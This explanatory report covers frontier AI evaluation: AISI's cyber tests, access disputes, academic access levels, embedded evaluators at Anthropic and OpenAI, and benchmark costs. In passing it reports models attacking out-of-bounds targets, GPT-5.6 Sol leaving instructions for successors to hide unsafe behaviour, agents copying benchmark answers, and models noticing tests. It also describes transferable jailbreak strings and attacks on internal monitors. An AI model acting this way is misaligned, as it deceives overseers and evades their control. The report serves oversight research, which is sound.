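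In the NCSC's own interpretation of the test, published the same day, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A university could have published the same finding, but few companies would have changed their plans because of it.

### Why a university would struggle to build one

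Building a test is a bigger obstacle than paying to run a model on it. A full run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, but Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. A university with enough money could hire a security company, but a review by an intelligence agency would be harder to arrange.

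An evaluator would need a version of the model without safeguards and a secure place to run it. AISI can test such versions because developers agree to let it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

Even a well-built range may not stay useful for long. Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. A doctoral student could work for much of a year on a test that no longer separates the best models by the time the paper comes out. A permanent institute can treat this as routine and start on the next version, which AISI is already doing.

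Universities can still contribute to cyber evaluation, as academics did by building ExploitGym. They are better placed to build collections of smaller tasks, which several groups can write separately and replace one at a time, than to build a whole company network, whose parts must all work together.

### Inspect, the software that anyone can use

AISI writes its tests with Inspect, a framework it has released as open-source software. A researcher supplies the tasks and a scoring rule. Inspect sends the tasks to a model, lets the model use tools over many turns if the test requires it, and passes the answers to a grader. University researchers can use Inspect too, which saves small groups from writing and debugging this code themselves.

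Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, and they would like the government to support it as an industry-wide standard. Shared software also lets academics contribute to pre-release evaluations without having access to the model themselves. If a university group writes its test in Inspect, AISI can run it on an unreleased model with little extra work, though the group would still depend on AISI to choose its test and share the result.

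### The dispute over British access

Voluntary access can be fragile, as AISI found in autumn 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners that did not include AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times reported that unnamed British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

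A letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, supports the main fact independently of those officials. He told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the story, but neither had replied when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

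A senior American official, also unnamed, told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. If that was the policy, AISI may have got early access to GPT-6 Astra because the American tests had finished in time, or because officials applied the policy unevenly.

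It is also unclear whether the request explains the decision about Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and no named person in these accounts connected the request to the decision.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement did not fully settle the matter, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name every model under test. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan was cautious about the future, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

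Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is also the time between Politico's story and a Telegraph report of 11 October, so the figure may reflect when the two stories were published rather than how long any restriction lasted. AISI's December results show that it tested a later OpenAI model with the safeguards off.

### Political direction and secrecy

The dispute was about who could test the models and when. Nobody in these accounts alleged that officials had changed a finding. The reported American reason was sensible, since a government that learns a model can break into its systems will want to repair them before more people have the model. But delay can still do harm, because a test that ends after release cannot inform the decision to release. If AISI has to wait for American approval, the American government partly decides how useful AISI's work is.

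Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this helps AISI act as an honest broker, and it does give British officials less reason to protect a domestic company. But it also gives them little leverage over developers. The United States has far more influence over the developers, and far more to gain from their success. An American institute that found a serious flaw in an American model would be reporting a problem in an industry that its own government wants to succeed.

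An institute that relies on companies' goodwill also has a reason to be polite to them. AISI's record here is reassuring. OpenAI's own system card included AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra went after out-of-bounds targets, and AISI published an account of its own failure in August. But readers see only what is made public, so they would have no easy way to know if AISI softened a conclusion or left out a test to keep a company friendly.

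Secrecy is harder to fix because much of it is justified. A government should not publish a detailed account of which steps in making a weapon a model can help with. But the classified knowledge that makes such a test realistic prevents most experts from checking it. AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, so anyone can take it into account when reading the result, whereas only people with security clearance could find a similar error in a classified weapons test.

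## How much access to models do academics get?

Most academics have no more access to a frontier model than any other customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January 2026 that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Outsiders can rarely use these to work out the exact conditions of a company's test, or whether the company softened a bad result. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside evaluators work inside the companies, but none of the organisations they have named is a university.

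### What each level of access makes testable

The public product, such as the ChatGPT app, is the right thing to test for studying what ordinary users experience. Whether a chatbot gives safe advice to a distressed teenager depends on the company's hidden instructions and filters as well as on the model. But researchers can't keep these constant, and the company can change them halfway through a study. If the advice gets worse, researchers can't tell whether the model or the filter caused it.

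An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's own software send requests to the model. The researcher can ask a question thousands of times, change one word at a time, or give the model tools for an agentic evaluation. Most academic benchmarks need only this kind of access. Black-box access is also enough to extract some hidden information. At the 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that extracted personal information from a model's training data and others that stole part of a commercial language model, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. An API is much less useful for showing that a model will not do something, because a thousand harmless answers do not rule out a harmful answer to a prompt that nobody tried.

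Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Researchers can then test how easily extra training removes the safeguards. Fine-tuning also helps with elicitation, because a model that fails a test but does well after training on a handful of examples probably had most of the ability already. A version without safeguards, like the helpful-only checkpoints that OpenAI gave SecureBio, shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Neither kind of access shows how the company trained the model or how it responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

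Some evaluations require internal information. Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. This access let METR compare what a model did with what it had written beforehand, and examine risks from models not yet available to the public. In return, METR could disclose only the non-public information that each company approved.

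The weights let researchers measure a model's internal activity and alter it. For example, they could look for a signal that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress the signal, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Asking the model whether it is treating the situation as a test is a poor substitute, since its answer may be wrong. But weights do not come with the training data or the company's records, so a researcher who has them may still be unable to find out why the model learned an unwanted behaviour.

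Only evaluators who work inside the company can find out what nobody wrote down. An engineer may know of problems that no test of the model would uncover, such as a monitor that misses one kind of agent or an alert that staff usually ignore.

### From the finished model to the company

The older argument for deeper access was mostly about the model itself. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. Apollo Research, a non-profit at the time, took part in the work and explained in its summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that evaluators should establish why a model behaves in a certain way as well as whether it does. White-box access also lets researchers mount stronger attacks. With the weights, a researcher can calculate which change to a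 prompt would push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer, whereas someone using an API has to guess.

Companies have an obvious reason to withhold a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager explored a compromise in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Under a research API, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and lets approved researchers do more with the model than customers can, such as fine-tuning it or reading some of its internal values. This reduces the risk of theft, but the company still decides who qualifies and which operations to allow.

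Since then, demands for access have shifted from the finished model to how a company builds and uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every place where it runs. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less informative. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

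OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that told its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Only someone with the training records could see what the company had been rewarding when the instructions first appeared.

The 2024 argument still applies. Training records can show when a behaviour emerged, but researchers may still need the weights to understand what changed inside the model. However, a research API of the kind proposed in 2023 would now leave out much of what evaluators most want to see.

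### Terms of use, bans and withdrawn models

Even ordinary access can be risky for an academic, because safety research often looks like abuse. A researcher testing a safeguard has to send requests that the company forbids. An automated system may suspend the account, which ends the study, and the researcher may also worry about legal action.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of use, and how they enforced them, discouraged good-faith research. They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers for good-faith safety work, and a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still cut off their access to the model halfway through an experiment.

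Software security has had such arrangements for years, along with established ways to report flaws and rewards for finding them. Reporting is much less formal in AI. Carlini told the workshop that his process was to write a paper and post it online. Researchers often don't know whom to tell, because a flaw in a model's API affects both the developer and every company that has built a product on it.

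The main objection to safe harbours for researchers is that criminals can call themselves researchers too. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends targeted safe harbours, which would protect only people who follow established best practice and would not leave a gap in liability for harm. This would suit a university with an ethics board and a legal office, but it might exclude a student who finds a serious flaw by accident and doesn't know what the best practice is.

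Many speakers at the October 2024 workshop repeated the call for legal and technical protection. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. The letter concerned the conditions for evaluators working with AI companies, so it isn't direct evidence about the 2024 proposal, but the signatories probably didn't think the companies had already settled the matter.

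Companies also withdraw models, and then no one outside the company can repeat the studies that used them. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its researcher access programme. This meant some of the work could still be repeated, but scientists who wanted to check a published result about Codex had to apply to its developer for access.

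Researcher access programmes usually make ordinary access cheaper rather than offering deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run schemes that give free API credits to applicants whose projects they approve. Longpre and colleagues considered such programmes a poor substitute for independent access because they reached a limited range of researchers and were not independent of the companies' interests. This lack of independence can matter even if a company doesn't reject critical projects, because applicants may propose research that they expect the company to like.

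Some academic groups work more closely with developers. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the 2024 workshop that the company had worked with Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models on its Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a broad set of benchmarks. She classed this as independent research that improves evaluation in general, separate from the specialist assessments OpenAI arranges with bodies such as government institutes. A group doing this kind of work can improve evaluation methods without learning much about an unreleased model.

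Access by invitation can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside safety assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible if the finding is a working method of attack, but harder to justify if the finding is that a safety claim was wrong, because the claim may be the only thing that needs fixing.

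### Can open-weight models stand in?

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Researchers can keep a copy of the model on their university's own computers, where nobody can suspend their access and the model will be the same in ten years. They can also fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and examine its internal activity, if they can pay for the hardware.

In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on AISI's hacking tasks, though the lag may differ for other skills. The lag behind companies' strongest models is probably longer, because AISI compared only released models and companies use stronger ones internally before releasing them.

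Evaluation methods carry over from open-weight models to commercial ones better than other findings do. Researchers can train a hidden flaw into an open-weight model and see whether a method finds it. Because they planted the flaw, they know the right answer, which they almost never do with a commercial model. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a harder one.

Some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, but unevenly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used small open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. They then tried the strings on closed models through the APIs. GPT-3.5 complied with most of the requests after the researchers tried several strings, whereas Claude 2 complied with about 2%. The researchers could find the strings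 because they had open weights, but they had to test each closed model to learn whether it was vulnerable.

Rates of misbehaviour measured in an open-weight model are a poor guide to the rates in other models. They depend on how a developer trained the model, and two models with equal scores in mathematics can differ a great deal in how often they lie or ignore instructions. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went after out-of-bounds targets, which a university could not have learned by studying an open-weight model. Researchers also cannot learn anything about another company's filters, monitors or staff from an open-weight model.

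A reasonable approach for academics is to look for an effect in open-weight models from several developers, find its cause with white-box methods, and then check through an API whether closed models behave the same way. If they do, the cause is probably the same, though the researchers can't confirm it. Open-weight models also deserve study for their own sake, because people use them and the developer can't recall them if someone finds a dangerous flaw.

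### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic responded that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

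The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another source explained that this is hard to settle by contract because the details a company most wants to protect can be the same ones readers need to judge a model's risk.

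Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Six METR staff received office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The French technology site Clubic adds that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

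Some material remains off limits, including customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and the models' architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they are necessary for the risk assessment. METR must also keep the team separate from the rest of the organisation, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

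METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Readers would then know that something important was missing, but they would have to rely on METR's judgment of how important it was.

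Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. At the lowest tier, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and publishes only with Anthropic's consent. The middle tier gives evaluators more access and the right to publish, subject to redactions. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access close to an employee's. Newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

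SecureBio has the lowest tier of access. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Once it finishes, Anthropic may consider giving it wider access and publication rights.

Accenture and its AI subsidiary Faculty will attack Anthropic's models in red-teaming exercises, evaluate their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase, even though one of its conditions for evaluators is that they should not depend on it financially. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Until then, Accenture has more reason to keep Anthropic happy than METR does, because Anthropic does not pay METR.

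Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence. They say it is too close to Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs create a weaker conflict of interest than a contract does, but they could affect which risks METR looks for. A university team from outside that movement might ask different questions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

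OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have quite different jobs.

| Assessor | Team and time | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring |
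| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the areas that Apollo will study, and OpenAI's version states them as claims: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion here means that a model tries to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. The advantage of this approach is that OpenAI has committed itself to claims that Apollo could test and find to be false.

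To check the claims, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, the results of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold material for being unfavourable. Apollo can't easily verify the reason for a refusal without seeing the material.

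OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI would not confirm this and Apollo could not find it in the records, Apollo could not include it in the public report. Apollo could say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, without saying what, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

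Transluce described the conditions of its access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can run some of its own tests and ask for more access, and it will report what OpenAI granted or refused.

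Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious because internal models are often the newest and most capable, and risks from internal use are a main reason for embedding evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them even if the public does not.

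METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful actions. It can sample checkpoints, read records from training and monitoring, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

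Goodfire is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to trust them than a Goodfire assessment designed for outside readers would.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give assessors the kind of access an employee has. Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not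 approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might deter employees with bad news about the company from making contact.

OpenAI said in a footnote that METR's assessment was less extensive than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones noted. The magazine, which disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also criticised the company for offering each assessor different terms. Different terms can be fair, since Goodfire and Transluce need different material, but they make it difficult to tell whether one assessor found less because there was less to find or because it had seen less.

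OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could get statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Ahmad described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims. These are fair points about a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but none of this answers the criticism that Altman promised something else.

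The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why the terms of access matter. METR and Redwood first expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on incomplete evidence. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings.

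They also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the report. This is a serious problem, and METR's stronger publication rights at Anthropic do not remove it, because Anthropic also gives evaluators access voluntarily.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance for judging how much confidence such work deserves. At the highest, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go some way towards the second-lowest, which requires auditors to rely less on the company's own statements. Apollo will depend more on OpenAI's account of which records exist and who knows about them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*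 reported in December that Nightingale researchers thought the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

### Why no university is inside

The published conditions suggest several reasons why the companies have chosen other organisations instead of universities. Embedded evaluators have to work on site for weeks or months, which is awkward for people who teach. They also need experience with frontier models, which is most easily gained through earlier privileged access. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A university could have a few employees screened, but it could not easily keep their work from colleagues and students in the way METR has to.

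The publication rules are a particular problem for doctoral students. A student who spent six weeks on an internal-only model under Transluce's terms could not put any of that work in a thesis. If the companies adopted a ban on working inside two of them at once, the comparative research that academics value would also be harder to do.

Universities could still become evaluators. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, and many university groups could meet that condition more easily than a paid consulting firm. Anthropic's lowest tier may also be realistic for them. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of one report at that tier, and a university group with the right expertise could do the same without working from Anthropic's offices, though it would have to accept that Anthropic could block publication.

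Academics could also supply tests for embedded evaluators to run, as they can for AISI. Transluce may use some of its own tools and evaluations on OpenAI's models, so it could include a test designed by a university group. OpenAI could still redact parts of the result, but the academics could publish the test in advance so that readers could judge its quality before anyone knew the model's score.

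## Can universities afford to test frontier models?

A university group can usually afford to run a standard benchmark once on a few frontier models. It has much more trouble paying for the repeated runs that make a result reliable, or for engineers to keep the test working as new models appear.

### What an evaluation costs

The most visible cost is model calls. Developers charge for every token a model reads or writes, and their prices vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. An agent calls the model again at each step, so a single attempt at a task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. An attempt that read 500,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 would cost $9 with Opus and about 6 cents with Flash.

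Agents often succeed at a task once and fail it the next time, so measuring their reliability requires repeated runs, which multiply the cost of testing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a case from TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, in which success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts.

Writing tasks and grading answers mostly take expert time. METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks, and one pass through them costs only $140 to $840 in computing. But METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison, each lasting up to eight hours.

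Grading with a language model instead of people can save money, but it can still be expensive. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine learning papers and has 8,316 grading criteria. According to Hugging Face, running one agent costs about $8,000 in model calls. Grading adds $1,320 with the small model o3-mini, but would add about $16,600 with the larger o1, about twice the cost of running the agent.

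Engineering is the easiest cost to leave out of a grant application, because it looks like something the researchers will do themselves.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led from Princeton, is probably the best public record of what it costs a university to evaluate AI agents. It was meant to make agents' results comparable. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and turns its output into actions. Earlier studies often paired different models with different scaffolds, so readers could not tell whether the model or the scaffold explained a difference in results, and these studies rarely reported costs.

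Kapoor and colleagues wrote software that starts an agent, gives it tasks, and records each model call and its price. They spread the work over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. They chose nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They tested nine models, ranging from GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to cheap ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. In total they paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 for each attempt by one agent at one task.

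Spending more money often improved accuracy very little. The most expensive model was more accurate than every cheaper one on only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with one scaffold, and GPT-5 cost $171 with another. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on 300 tasks.

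Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract overstates this by describing effort as "reducing accuracy" in most runs, since the 21 comparisons include ties. The team also ran each combination only once. Chance could easily produce this result even if extra reasoning made no difference.

The team learned more from the records of what agents did than from their scores. It searched the records with a language model and checked a sample by hand. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that leaks a user's card details scores zero, the same as one that declines to answer, so accuracy scores can't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser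 or a missing file, so some low scores were partly due to problems with the test.

Much of the work was routine engineering. Before HAL existed, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. Some providers changed the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and an update to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds. After paying for the runs, the team discovered that one TAU-bench scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, so they had to discard those results. The paper has 31 authors, and the project had grants from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and free credits from OpenAI.

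Even so, the team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected those runs to cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project. Running every combination eight times would have cost about $320,000. Hugging Face reports that by April 2026 HAL had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

### How many tasks does a comparison need?

A benchmark score is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of tasks. If an agent solves a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An agent that solves half of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so its true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended reporting the standard error beside every score, which few developers did at the time.

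Suppose a group wants to distinguish an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks from one that succeeds on 55%. If each agent attempts *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is √((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45)/*n*), or √(0.4975/*n*). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which requires a difference about 2.8 times its standard error. Solving 0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.4975/*n*) gives *n* ≈ 1,560 tasks for each agent.

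*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses HAL's records to calculate the cost per task on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of real software bugs. The cost ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort.

| Cost per task | One agent, 1,560 tasks | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (cheapest) | $125 | $250 |
| $3.26 (median) | $5,100 | $10,200 |
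| $32 (most expensive) | $50,000 | $100,000 |

These prices assume that both agents cost the same per task, each attempts every task once, the grading is free of errors, and 2025 prices still apply. They exclude the cost of writing tasks, checking grades and engineering. The calculation also treats the two agents' results as unrelated. If both attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, the researcher can compare them task by task and needs fewer tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, about 780 tasks are enough, and the cost of the expensive comparison falls to $50,000.

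The group would run out of tasks before it ran out of money on the cheaper models, because SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50. Repeating the tasks would remove only some of the uncertainty. In Miller's example, the chances of solving each task are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a third of the variance comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. With 50 tasks, the standard error would start at 7.1 points and never fall below 4.1, however often the group repeated them. If an expert needed one working day to write and check each new task, the missing 1,510 would take more than six years.

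Related tasks add to the uncertainty, since ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages. On DROP, a reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for these calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

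### Shrinking the benchmark

Universities can save money by running fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers can cut question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the rankings, but agentic benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, though both figures need qualification.

The first comes from *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues at IBM (2023). They studied Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which has about 65,000 questions. Their method first tests a model on a small sample and stops if the model is clearly too weak to need a precise rank. Otherwise it moves on to larger samples, and a contender for first place gets the full test. On seven new models, this reduced computing by a factor of up to 200.

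That saving is real for weak models, but the method saves least on top-ranked models, which are the ones a group studying frontier models mostly cares about. Even the full HELM could not reliably separate models ranked next to each other. The savings also came from dropping questions within each dataset, while dropping whole datasets made the ranking unreliable.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,000 questions, from 100 carefully chosen ones. According to Hugging Face, the error was about 2%. The method works because a model's answers to a few questions predict its answers to many others. A 2% error is acceptable for a rough score but too large to separate two models that are one point apart.

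The agentic figure comes from Ndzomga, who removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, making them 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. These reductions are slightly below Hugging Face's range. He kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. The rankings from the smaller sets stayed close to the originals, with an average correlation of 0.94.

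Agentic benchmarks can't be shortened as much because they start small. The seven benchmarks had between 45 and 307 tasks, and each task requires a sequence of actions, so there are few cheap, redundant tasks to remove. A set of tasks chosen with one scaffold still ranks agents fairly well under another, but it predicts their scores much less accurately.

This limits where the method is safe to use. A customer choosing between two agents needs a ranking, but a safety tester may need to know whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, and Ndzomga advises against using the method for that kind of claim. Someone also has to run the full benchmark on five to ten agents first. A sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy, and people most want results on frontier models after such a jump.

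*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) projects a larger saving. The Stanford-led study estimated how well a ranking of models would hold up on new tasks and with new scaffolds. It measured this from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences between scores are entirely due to lasting differences between models. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This approach could cut costs by up to 83%, but that projection applies only to ranking models across many kinds of work.

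In the same study, even an unlimited number of additional tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. A group with $10,000 to spend may therefore learn more by trying another scaffold than by adding tasks.

Other researchers are trying to make each run cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping an agent once its success or failure is predictable. Little of this helps with benchmarks that require the agent to train a model, because most of the expense is in the training. Hugging Face found no general way to shrink these benchmarks.

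### Money and computing

The table shows the resources of each kind of evaluator. The figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Group | Money | Computing | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| University (HAL) | About $40,000 for runs (2025) | Rented cloud machines and free OpenAI credits (2025) | 31 co-authors (2025) |
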